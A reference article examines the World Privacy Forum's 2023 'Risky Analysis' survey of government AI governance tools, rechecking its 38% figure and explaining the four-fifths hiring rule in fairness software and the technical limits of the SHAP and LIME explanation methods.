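# The World Privacy Forum's "Risky Analysis" report on AI governance tools (2023)

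## What the report surveyed and how it reached its 38% figure

In December 2023 the World Privacy Forum, a US non-profit that researches privacy and data governance, published *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a survey of the questionnaires, frameworks, software and online catalogues that governments and international bodies offer for judging AI systems. The report set out to gather evidence on what these tools do and who publishes them, and it warned that a weak tool can create false confidence in an AI system. Kate Kaye, a journalist by background, is the Forum's deputy director. Pam Dixon founded the Forum and directs it. Dixon also belonged to the expert group that drafted the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Both women belong to the OECD's network of AI experts, and their report criticises the OECD's own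 catalogue of tools. It also criticises a toolkit from the Inter-American Development Bank, whose project coordinator, Cristina Pombo Rivera, is listed among the report's reviewers.

### What counts as an AI governance tool

Kaye and Dixon define an AI governance tool as a "socio-technical" means of mapping, measuring or managing AI systems and their risks to put trustworthy AI into practice. "Trustworthy AI" is shorthand for lists of principles like the OECD's, which include fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability. The definition excludes statutes, regulations and common law. It covers the stage after a government has agreed on principles, when an official or an engineer has to take a specific step, such as filling in a form, running a test or writing a clause into a contract.

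The report sorts tools into types, and most tools combine several. The simplest type is practical guidance, such as the standard bidding terms for AI projects from ChileCompra, Chile's public purchasing directorate. An agency that buys an AI system under these terms must consider statistical measures of equity, and the agency, not the vendor, must decide which measures suit the case. In *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Kaye conceded that a bidding form does not look much like a tool, but argued that it belongs in the survey because it shapes what governments buy.

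Other tools consist largely of self-assessment questions. One example is the checklist that Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman gives to agencies that automate administrative decisions. A process framework lays out steps to follow. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending and programmes for Congress, wrote one with audit procedures for AI.

Some tools also produce a score. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal institutions must complete, is a questionnaire whose answers carry points. The total sets the system's impact level, from little or no impact to very high impact, and the level determines which safeguards apply, such as peer review, bias testing or human involvement in the decision. When Canada's immigration department assessed a system for sorting visitor applications, it answered that the system would replace human judgement. That answer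 added four points, and the system was rated level 2, a moderate impact.

Technical frameworks and software, which Singapore's AI Verify combines, examine AI systems in more detail. A company downloads AI Verify, imports its own model and works through 11 process checks and a set of technical tests, with 85 testable criteria in all. The last type is the catalogue, which gathers other people's tools. The OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI includes tools ranging from bias-auditing code to commercial auditing services.

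### How Kaye and Dixon made the survey

Kaye told Hendrix that the research began around the end of April 2023. It closed on 31 October, apart from a few minor updates. Kaye and Dixon examined how widespread the tools are, where they appear, who made them, what they are for, and how far they meet their stated aims. They took what they call a limited sample from 13 national jurisdictions and several international bodies, and left out tools published by companies.

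Besides collecting tools, the researchers read studies from 2017 to 2023 on methods for measuring the fairness of AI systems and explaining how they reach their outputs. They chose these topics because policymakers everywhere seemed to care about them. Every tool in the core sample deals with fairness, and all but one deal with explainability. The researchers also studied quality control in older fields and interviewed specialists, including the computer scientists Cynthia Rudin of Duke University and Tim Miller of the University of Queensland, and Maria Paz Hermosilla Cornejo, who directs a public-innovation laboratory at a Chilean university that took part in the country's work on ethical algorithms.

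The survey covered more than 30 items. Kaye and Dixon judged that 18 of them fully satisfied the definition, and the percentages are based only on those 18. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tools & Features Comparison* lists them all. Four come from US federal bodies, three from Singapore and two from India (one national, one from the state of Tamil Nadu). Australia, Canada, Chile, Dubai, Ghana, New Zealand and the United Kingdom each contributed one, as did the OECD and the Inter-American Development Bank. Half the sample comes from three countries, and only one tool comes from a European government.

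### What "off-label" means

The survey's best-known finding concerns what Kaye and Dixon call off-label use. A doctor prescribes a drug off-label when it is for a use that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved. Similarly, a method is off-label when someone applies it outside the setting it was designed for. The comparison does not imply that every such use is wrong. According to an article on prescribing that the report quotes, off-label use is most dangerous when it lacks solid evidence, and the same test makes sense for a metric.

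Kaye and Dixon identified three methods that scholars had criticised. One is the four-fifths rule, a 1978 US guideline for spotting discrimination in hiring, which programmers have since written into general-purpose fairness software. The other two, SHAP and LIME, are techniques for explaining why a model produced a particular output, but researchers have found that both can mislead.

The label "off-label" suits the four-fifths rule best, since the rule came from one country's employment practice. It fits SHAP only partly. SHAP rests on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing credit among the players of a game, but later researchers adapted the formula for machine learning. The label hardly fits LIME, which its inventors presented in 2016 as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. People use LIME for exactly that, and the complaint is that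 it does the job unreliably. Kaye and Dixon's formal finding leaves room for such cases because it covers "off-label, unsuitable, or out-of-context" uses, but their table of results lists all three methods under "off-label".

### The seven flagged tools

Kaye and Dixon flagged a tool if it mentions, recommends or incorporates any of the three methods. They also flagged tools that name one of three open-source fairness packages linked to the four-fifths rule: Aequitas, from the University of Chicago; AI Fairness 360, which IBM first developed; and BlackBoxAuditing. Only one of the 18 tools appears to name the rule itself, so including these packages affects the count. In total, they flagged seven tools. The table below follows the report's Appendix C, and its last column summarizes their descriptions of each case.

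| Publisher | Tool | Method found | What the publisher did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChileCompra (Chile) | Standard bidding terms for data science and AI projects | LIME | Suggestion: offers it as a possible explanation tool |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Data science toolkit in the collection *fAIr LAC in a box* | Shapley values (SHAP) | Worked lesson: presents the method for deep neural networks and includes it in a detailed workbook section |
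| NITI Aayog (India) | Responsible AI approach document, part 1 | SHAP, LIME | Passing mention |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Veritas fairness assessment methodology | Four-fifths rule, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME | Suggestion: refers to the rule as a measure and to the packages as common tools; an earlier document allows SHAP or LIME, with a warning |
| Infocomm Media Development Authority (Singapore) | AI Verify | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | Built-in software: ships a SHAP plug-in; a 2022 pilot document also lists AI Fairness 360 in the package |
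| US Government Accountability Office | AI accountability framework | AI Fairness 360 | Passing mention, as an example of guidance |
| OECD | Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI | SHAP, LIME and all three fairness packages | Catalogue listing: 15 entries, which the tally treats as one tool |

Seven out of 18 is 38.9%, which the report gives as "more than 38%".

### How much depends on the bar

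The criterion "mention, recommend, or incorporate" is easy to meet. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy body, met it by briefly mentioning SHAP and LIME in a paper about principles. The Government Accountability Office met it indirectly, by citing AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance on fairness, accountability, transparency and safety. AI Fairness 360 contains several algorithms for reducing bias, and the documentation for one of them, the Disparate Impact Remover, cites a 2015 paper that adopts a generalised version of the four-fifths rule's 80% threshold. An auditor could follow the Office's citation and use other parts of the package without encountering that rule.

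The tally also does not record whether a tool's guidance warns about the methods it mentions. In 2020 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, wrote that banks could use LIME or SHAP, but added that such techniques "may themselves introduce bias". It also said in that document that every fairness measure has limitations and that the choice among them depends on context. Kaye and Dixon make much the same points. Veritas would stay on the list regardless, because the Authority's later guidance refers to the four-fifths rule. But its entries for SHAP and LIME count as much as a plug-in that computes SHAP values.

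The stricter tally below uses the same descriptions, but it is this reference's own reading, not a result from *Risky Analysis*. Each row includes the tools from the row above and adds those that meet a looser standard.

| What the publisher must have done | Tools added | Running total | Share of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built the method into software or taught it step by step | AI Verify; Inter-American Development Bank | 2 | 11% |
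| Put it forward as something to use | Chile; Veritas | 4 | 22% |
| Listed it in a catalogue | OECD | 5 | 28% |
| Mentioned it at all | India; US Government Accountability Office | 7 | 39% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Chile's terms list LIME alongside other options, including counterfactual explanations (which show what change in the input would have altered the result), and a reader could fairly class that as a mention. On balance, about a quarter of the sample offered a criticised method for use in some form, and two tools provided one directly to users.

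There is still a case for the low bar, because official documents lend authority to whatever they name. A company bidding for a Chilean contract will reasonably assume that the buyer accepts a method named in the bidding terms, whether or not the terms recommend it. Kaye and Dixon argue that methods that enter policy guidance can shape for years how a society understands AI systems. Governments evidently know that a listing can look like approval. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation attached a notice to its collection of techniques saying that inclusion did not mean government endorsement, and Singapore did something similar with a catalogue of tests for language models.

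This justifies counting mentions but not describing them all as faulty fixes, since a sentence in an Indian policy paper, for example, isn't a fix. Kaye told Hendrix that 38% of the tools "included faulty AI fixes", a phrase VentureBeat also used in its headline, *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*. Later in the same interview, Kaye was more exact, saying that the tools mentioned SHAP or LIME or suggested methods that encode the 80% rule.

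### Checking the report's own numbers

*Risky Analysis* is inconsistent about how many tools mention SHAP or LIME. In its discussion of explainability, the report counts six such tools from national governments, then adds a multilateral catalogue with 12 relevant items. Appendix C supports only four national tools: one from Chile, one from India and two from Singapore. The footnote to the passage lists those four with the Inter-American Development Bank's handbook and the OECD's catalogue. Six is therefore the correct total for all publishers, and the main text counts the OECD catalogue twice.

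The report also gives two different numbers for the items in the OECD catalogue, "at least 12" in the findings and 15 in the appendix, in both the web version and the PDF. The figures are compatible because 12 of the 15 entries concern SHAP, other uses of Shapley values, or LIME, and the other three concern the four-fifths rule. In a smaller omission, the appendix lists only Shapley values for the Inter-American Development Bank, although the Bank's collection includes a case study that mentions Aequitas. None of these discrepancies changes the count of seven.

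The 38% figure could change with the choice of the 18 tools. Kaye and Dixon finalised their definition of AI governance tools on 10 November 2023, ten days after the research closed, so its final wording cannot have been a rule fixed in advance. Some exclusions are also hard to explain by that wording. Kaye and Dixon call the British portfolio a collection of AI governance tools and note that some of its entries use SHAP, yet they left it out of the 18. They also left out UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which helps buyers of AI evaluate a system and which they did not link to any criticised method. Adding the British portfolio would make the result 8 of 19, or 42%. Adding both would make it 8 of 20, or 40%. Neither change would affect the headline finding much, though in a sample this small each borderline decision moves the figure by two or three points.

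### What 18 tools can show

Kaye and Dixon say that they did not examine every tool and that nobody can easily count how many exist. They chose their 18 partly for geographical spread, so the sample can't be used to estimate a share of all tools. Even if the 18 had been drawn at random and 7 had the feature, a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) would run from about 20% to 61%. The survey therefore supports the claim "more than a third of AI governance tools" only for the tools on its own list.

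"Risky Analysis" found that by late 2023 official material from Chile, India, Singapore, the United States and two international organisations included criticised methods, sometimes as working code. Even without random sampling, these cases are enough to show that publication by a public body did not guarantee that anyone had checked the method against the research.

The 38% figure is a share of all 18 tools, but only eight of them appear, from Kaye and Dixon's descriptions, to name a particular technical method for testing or explaining a model. Seven of those eight were flagged because they named a method the report criticises. The eighth is Singapore's catalogue of evaluations for generative AI, which recommends tests designed for language models. Tools such as Canada's questionnaire and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights were very unlikely to be flagged, because they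 set out questions or principles rather than methods. The popularity of SHAP, LIME and AI Fairness 360 at the time probably explains much of why the tools that named methods were nearly all flagged, and that popularity is close to what worried Kaye and Dixon.

The count could also be too low, because it covers only three methods and would miss a tool that relied on some other flawed measure. Flagging a tool also doesn't show how it affected anyone. The survey's fifth question was how far the tools meet their stated aims, and answering it would require testing each tool on a real system, not just finding a method's name in a document. Kaye and Dixon acknowledge one large gap in their evidence, which is that they do not know how many people using software with the 80% threshold built in are aware of where the threshold came from.

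## The four-fifths hiring rule in fairness software

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. To apply it, an investigator calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants the employer selected, and divides it by the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 60 of the 100 men who apply and 30 of the 100 women, the selection rates are 60% and 30%, and the ratio is 0.5. Because that is below four-fifths (0.8), federal agencies will "generally" regard it as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact is nearly synonymous with disparate impact, the legal concept of a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group.

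The same paragraph of the Guidelines lists exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 might not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive produced an unusual pool of candidates. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may look at a longer period or at how the same procedure worked elsewhere. The Guidelines apply only to employment decisions and do not cover the federal laws on age and disability discrimination.

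### Where a bare ratio misleads

Without those exceptions, the ratio gives some odd results.

| Case | Rates | Ratio | Result at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, 100 applicants per group | 60% and 30% | 0.50 | Fail |
| Hiring, 5 applicants per group | 3 of 5 and 2 of 5 | 0.67 | Fail |
| Hiring, 10,000 applicants per group | 90% and 75% | 0.83 | Pass |
| Loan approvals | 98% and 96% | 0.98 | Pass |
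| Refusals of the same loans | 2% and 4% | 0.50 | Fail |

The employer with five applicants per group fails because of one person. If it has five jobs to fill, it cannot pass, because the most even split possible is three to two. The employer with 10,000 applicants per group passes, although it hires 1,500 fewer people from one group than from the other. That gap is about 28 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

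The loan figures come from counting the same decisions in two ways. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that swapping the favourable outcome for the unfavourable one generally changes the ratio. In hiring, the Guidelines specify that selections are counted. A programmer who applies the ratio in another field has to choose which outcome to count, and where nearly everyone gets a loan, that choice decides the result. If the best-placed group has a 98% approval rate, another group's rate must be below 78.4% to fail the test on approvals.

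### How the rule entered code

The four-fifths rule's route into software began with *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), a computer science paper by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues that appeared at a conference in 2015. They defined a data set as having disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes, divided by the majority's, is 0.8 or less. They acknowledged that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", that an employer can justify a disparity by business necessity, and that their definition ignores statistical significance.

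The definition also changes the rule. The Guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest rate, but Feldman and colleagues compare the minority with the majority. If an employer hires 30% of majority applicants and 60% of minority applicants, the ratio is 0.5 under the Guidelines but 2 under the new formula, which therefore raises no flag. The formula also works for any yes-or-no decision about any two groups. One of the paper's three test data sets came from a US dispute over firefighters' promotions, which the Guidelines cover. Another held German credit records, which the researchers split by age at 25. The Guidelines don't cover lending, age or decisions made in Germany.

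Fairness toolkits, packages of code for testing models, then spread the threshold further. The main example in Aequitas counts any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 (1 divided by 0.8) as fair, citing the 80% rule. Watkins and colleagues found that Aequitas also applies this range to other measures, such as the false positive rate, the share of people wrongly flagged among those who should not be. A model that wrongly flags 12% of one group and 10% of another would therefore pass, even though the hiring guideline behind the range sets no standard for error rates. AI Fairness 360 includes the threshold in an interactive tutorial and in a worked example on medical spending. BlackBoxAuditing takes its method for altering data from Feldman and colleagues. Official documents, such as the fairness guidance from Singapore's central bank, then named the toolkits.

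### What the Disparate Impact Remover does

Kaye and Dixon tie AI Fairness 360 to the four-fifths rule through one component, the Disparate Impact Remover, because its documentation cites the 2015 paper. The paper sets out the repair as follows:

1. Separate the records by protected group, for example women and men.
2. Within each group, rank everyone on one numerical feature, such as a test score.
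3. At each rank, take the score from each group and find the median, which for two groups is the midpoint.
4. Give everyone at that rank the median score, then repeat the process for the next feature.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores on the SAT, a US college entrance test. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so the repair gives both a score of 625. Each group then averages 475. The repair doesn't change the order within each group or the recorded outcome that a model will learn to predict.

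Nobody can now tell from the score alone whether a person is a man or a woman. But the proof covers only one feature at a time, and someone could still infer a person's group from a combination of repaired features. Full repair may also make predictions less accurate, so the user can choose partial repair. At half strength, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5.

None of these steps uses an 80% threshold. The user sets the amount of repair, from none to full, and the procedure never checks whether the resulting selection rates reach four-fifths. The paper uses the threshold elsewhere, in a test of whether a data set could produce disparate impact at all. An auditor trains a model to guess each person's group from the other data and averages its error rates for the two groups. Random guessing would give an average of 50%. The data set passes if the average stays above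 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the minority selected, so the cut-off is 45% when β is 40%. The 8 comes from the four-fifths rule, because half of (1/0.8 − 1) is 1/8.

The Remover does not apply the 80% threshold, though it cites research that uses it. The same is true of the repair method that BlackBoxAuditing borrowed. Kaye and Dixon were right that AI Fairness 360 contains the 80% figure, but the figure is in the tutorials, not in the component they singled out.

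Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law on employment discrimination, has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex. An employer that used the Remover to repair its test scores, as in the SAT example, could therefore break the same law that the four-fifths rule is meant to enforce. Feldman and colleagues noted that their approach resembles selection practices that had recently come under legal scrutiny.

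### The case against borrowing the rule

Kaye and Dixon object to the rule's use in AI governance on three grounds: toolkits apply it outside the United States, they apply it outside employment, and they leave out the legal judgement that surrounds it. The third objection rests mainly on a technical report by Watkins and colleagues, published by Parity Technologies, where two of them, McKenna and Chen, worked. Watkins and colleagues call the borrowing "epistemic trespassing", which means that experts in one field pass judgement in another where they lack competence. They argue that programmers took a rule of thumb used by federal enforcement agencies and gave it the name of a whole body of law.

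A disparate impact case involves several steps that a ratio cannot replace. The plaintiff must first choose a fair comparison. In a complaint about women firefighters in Brooklyn, the benchmark could be the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and some plaintiffs in other cases have lost because they chose too broad a population. The plaintiff then needs a statistical test, and accepted tests can disagree, as those used by the two sides' experts did in a 2016 case against San Francisco. The plaintiff must also connect the disparity to a particular practice. Under the statute, quoted in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024), a court may treat the whole decision process as one practice only if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity, and the plaintiff can reply that a less discriminatory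 alternative exists. According to Watkins and colleagues, courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths ratio, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) supports them on this point. It describes computer scientists as modelling an idealised version of the doctrine that ignores how narrowly US courts apply it. For example, *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a survey of the field, states that if a group's rate falls below 80% of the highest, "then there is a disparate impact". This omits the rule's words "generally" and "evidence", although the survey does add that disparate impact is not in itself illegal.

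Charlotte Burrows, then chair of the EEOC, gave a similar warning in June 2023. She told a conference on algorithmic fairness that the rule was "a check", one standard that investigators use at the start of an inquiry. She found it "worrisome" when employers or vendors suggested that reaching 80% was enough, because smaller differences can also be unlawful. The legal scholarship implies that failing the ratio does not prove a company broke the law either.

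Watkins and colleagues considered only the rule's validity in court and, for brevity, set aside how regulators use it. Because the agencies wrote the rule for regulators, the paper is strong evidence against treating the ratio as a legal finding but much weaker evidence against using it as a first check. As a measure of the toolkits' reach, they counted at least 600,000 downloads in February 2022, but more than half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which they praise for not suggesting a threshold.

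### How much of the criticism reaches the government tools

Veritas is the only tool in Kaye and Dixon's sample that appears to name the four-fifths rule. It fits the complaint well because it brings a US hiring rule into Singaporean finance. But Kaye told Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, that the researchers did not know enough about Veritas to judge how much the reference mattered in practice, though she found it concerning that the rule appeared at all.

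Three other tools, from the US Government Accountability Office, Singapore's AI Verify project and the OECD, are connected to the rule only through toolkits. All three mention AI Fairness 360, but this is weak evidence that anyone applied the 80% threshold, because that toolkit also offers unrelated methods. One of these, adversarial debiasing, trains a model so that a second model cannot guess people's group from the first model's predictions.

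The rule also affects the headline count less than the space given to it would suggest. Without the rule and the toolkits, the count of flagged tools would fall only from seven to six, because every flagged tool except the Accountability Office's also mentions SHAP, LIME or Shapley values. The four-fifths case is an unusually well-documented example of how a number can be repeated without its conditions as it passes from a regulation to a research paper, and then to software and official guidance.

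### The ratio as a first check

There are good reasons to keep the ratio. An outsider can calculate it from four numbers, without seeing the model or the employer's reasons, which helps a regulator with few staff and thousands of employers to watch. It also measures the size of a gap, which significance tests do not. If an automated system screens 100,000 people from each of two groups and passes 50% of one and 49% of the other, the difference is highly significant, at about 4.5 standard errors. But the ratio is 0.98, and few people would make that gap their first priority. Significance tests pick up trivial differences more often as an AI system screens more people, so a measure of size becomes more useful. A fixed cut-off also makes it harder for a company to choose a standard after seeing its results.

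This is a sound defence of the ratio as a reason to look further, but toolkits often use it as the final test. In the Aequitas report, a group within the range will "pass" the audit, and a developer who sees that word has little reason to check the sample size or look for a fairer model. The argument also does not show that 0.8 is the right cut-off anywhere else. A competition in which 1% of one group and 0.7% of another succeed would fail with a gap of 0.3 percentage points, while the lender in the earlier example could pass with a gap of 19 points.

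A better practice would be to report the ratio with the underlying counts, the difference in percentage points and a significance test, and to leave the cut-off to people who know the field. Fairlearn does part of this by giving the ratio without a threshold, but that does not always stop people from using 80%. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who saw no threshold in Fairlearn, looked in AI Fairness 360 and then used 80%.

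### The rule's legal standing in 2026

Since Kaye and Dixon's report appeared, the US government has turned against disparate-impact law. An executive order of April 2025, quoted in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), announced a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Justice Department then repealed its disparate-impact regulations without public comment. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Education Department dropped the standard for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

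In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office objected that the Guidelines base liability on effects alone and so push employers towards decisions based on race. The office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Watkins and colleagues also object to relying on a number alone, but they want a fuller legal inquiry, whereas the office's reading would make most disparate-impact claims much harder to win.

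The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines. Its regulatory agenda, which National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) analysed in July, projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, though such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency was close to acting and that the White House was reviewing the proposal. The EEOC says withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. It would also leave Title VII unchanged, so workers and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims. Employers would lose the official method for showing that a selection procedure is related to the job.

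Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, defends disparate-impact law as one of the few existing ways to hold automated hiring to account. In Burrows's reading, the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, which a selection ratio cannot show.

AI audits will keep using ratios whatever happens to the federal guidelines, because a growing number of states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools. New York City began enforcing its rules in 2023. Like the 1978 Guidelines, they require an auditor to divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, but they don't set a minimum passing ratio.

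## SHAP and LIME as official methods of explanation

Kaye and Dixon's other case concerns SHAP and LIME, two methods of explaining a model's predictions, which they call "popular but faulty". When a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, the applicant, the bank and the regulator may all want to know which facts about the applicant affected the decision, but a complex model does not show this. SHAP and LIME each assign a number to the inputs, or features, behind a single prediction. They need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work with any type of model, and both are available as free, well-documented software.

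### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) assigns each feature a share of the gap between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction. For a model of Californian house prices, local income might score +0.92 and the age of the housing −0.22. All the scores add up to the gap.

The division follows Shapley's formula. Imagine that the players in a game join a team one at a time. A player's contribution is the change in the team's payoff when that player joins, and the Shapley value is the average contribution over every possible order of joining. For feature i out of n features:

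φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is how much adding i to S changes the payoff. In SHAP, the payoff v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known.

A model cannot run with inputs missing, so the software has to fill in the unknown features. The two standard methods are marginal (also called interventional), which draws values from the whole data set regardless of the known features, and conditional, which draws only values that fit the known features.

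Suppose a model uses only income, and its prediction for one applicant is 10 points above average. The data also contain an exact copy of income under another name. The table gives the payoffs relative to the average prediction.

| Features known | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 10 | 10 |
| Copy | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| **Credit to income** | **10** | **5** |
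| **Credit to copy** | **0** | **5** |

In the marginal version, income adds 10 whether it joins first or second, and the copy adds nothing. In the conditional version, income can be read from the copy, so whichever feature joins first adds the full 10 and the other adds nothing. Each feature therefore averages 5.

Both results follow correctly from the formula. The 10 and 0 describe what the model computes, while the 5 and 5 describe which facts carry information about the prediction. The choice matters a great deal if one feature is sensitive. If a model uses postcodes that perfectly track race, the marginal version gives race no credit and the conditional version gives it half. An auditor who used the marginal version to look for discrimination through a proxy would miss it.

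Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it using the conditional version. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), they later favoured the marginal version, which the most common software also computes. The software usually has to estimate the values because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at 30 features.

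### How LIME fits a simple model near one case

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the procedure in *Annexe 3* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions. In outline:

1. Generate many random variations of the case.
2. Run the complex model on each one.
3. Give the most weight to the variations closest to the original case.
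4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results.
5. Read the simple model's coefficients as the importance of each feature near that case.

LIME's result depends on which cases count as near the one it is explaining. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who earns at least £40,000, and an applicant earns £41,000. If LIME samples incomes between £40,500 and £41,500, the model approves every variation, so the fitted line is flat and income seems not to matter. If LIME samples between £36,000 and £46,000, the model refuses some variations and income seems decisive. The ICO notes that nobody has settled how to define the neighbourhood.

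Repeated runs can differ even at the same width, because each run draws new random variations and one may include more refusals than another. Kaye and Dixon, citing their interview with Tim Miller, write that a second run on the same case will give a different explanation. That is too strong, since a fixed random seed reproduces the output exactly and larger samples reduce the variation. Fixing the seed or enlarging the sample still doesn't determine how wide the neighbourhood should be.

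Kaye and Dixon also attribute the faults of both methods to approximating a complex model with a linear one. That describes LIME well. Some SHAP software uses a linear fit to speed up the calculation, but the Shapley value itself is an average of changes in the model's own output, and exact calculation would not fix its main problems.

### The evidence Kaye and Dixon used

The case against SHAP rests mainly on *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues. It finds defects in both versions through mathematical argument, without experiments of its own.

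In the conditional version, the credit depends on which features the analyst lists. Deleting the copy in the example above raises income's credit from 5 to 10, and adding a second copy lowers it to 3.3, even though the model stays the same. The marginal version avoids this problem, but it runs the model on combinations that cannot occur, such as a high income with a low value in its copy. A model that uses both columns was not trained on such cases, but its predictions for them still affect the explanation.

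Both versions have other problems. If a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero, SHAP splits the credit equally, even when one value is 1 and the other is 10. A positive score also does not mean that more of a feature would help. For example, a model might rate people as 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average rating is 0, and someone with x = 1 gets the highest possible rating, 2, so SHAP gives x a score of +2. Raising x would lower that person's rating. But SHAP gives sensible scores for a linear model with independent features, where each feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from its average.

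Kaye and Dixon also cite *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), a study of how data scientists use interpretability tools. Kaur, Nori and colleagues held six pilot interviews with data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197. Many could not accurately describe what SHAP's output represented, yet they used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. Some trusted SHAP because it was popular. The study also covered software for building models that people can read directly, and its warning about misplaced trust applies to that software as well as to SHAP.

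*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) examines how organisations use explanations. About twenty interviews covered teams that did not yet use explanation tools, and a separate set covered existing uses. Across some 30 organisations, feature importance was the most common technique, and Shapley values were the most common form of it. The interviews show that people had adopted the method, but not whether its explanations were right.

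Finally, Kaye and Dixon point to research showing that people can manipulate the explanations both methods produce.

### What later work has proved

The example in which raising x backfires is one case of a general theorem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers every method whose scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, and which, when features do not interact, scores each feature as if it were the only one. This includes SHAP but not LIME.

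Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on how reliably a person can use a SHAP score to decide whether raising a feature would raise the prediction. However the person reads the score, the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the truth is yes and the guaranteed rate when the truth is no cannot add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin already reaches that limit, with a rate of 0.5 in each case.

For example, two models that use income as their only feature might both predict 60 for an applicant and average 50 across the population. SHAP would give income +10 in both models, even if one model's prediction rises with income near the applicant's income and the other's falls.

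The theorem applies to models flexible enough to behave one way near a case and another way far from it, which includes ordinary neural networks but not linear models. It is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often SHAP misleads in practice. To test that, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They took 20 cases from each set, moved features up and down by as much as 10% of their range, and checked whether the attribution scores matched what the model did.

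SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but no method did on images. Miller's advice to Kaye and Dixon, by contrast, was harsher on LIME than on SHAP. The reliable alternative is to change the feature and rerun the model. By one of the paper's calculations, about 20,000 runs can check ten features with no false alarms and catch over 90% of real effects, provided the model's output does not change too abruptly.

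Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva judge SHAP by a different standard, which is whether it identifies the features that settle a prediction. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) they show that exact Shapley values can give such a feature zero while giving credit to one that plays no part in settling the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the finding to yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. A small example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*:

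| Feature A | Feature B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both features are 1, feature A alone guarantees the prediction, because the model returns 1 whenever A is 1. Yet SHAP gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.25. Learning A first raises the expected prediction from the average of 0.75 to 1, but learning A after B lowers it from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel out.

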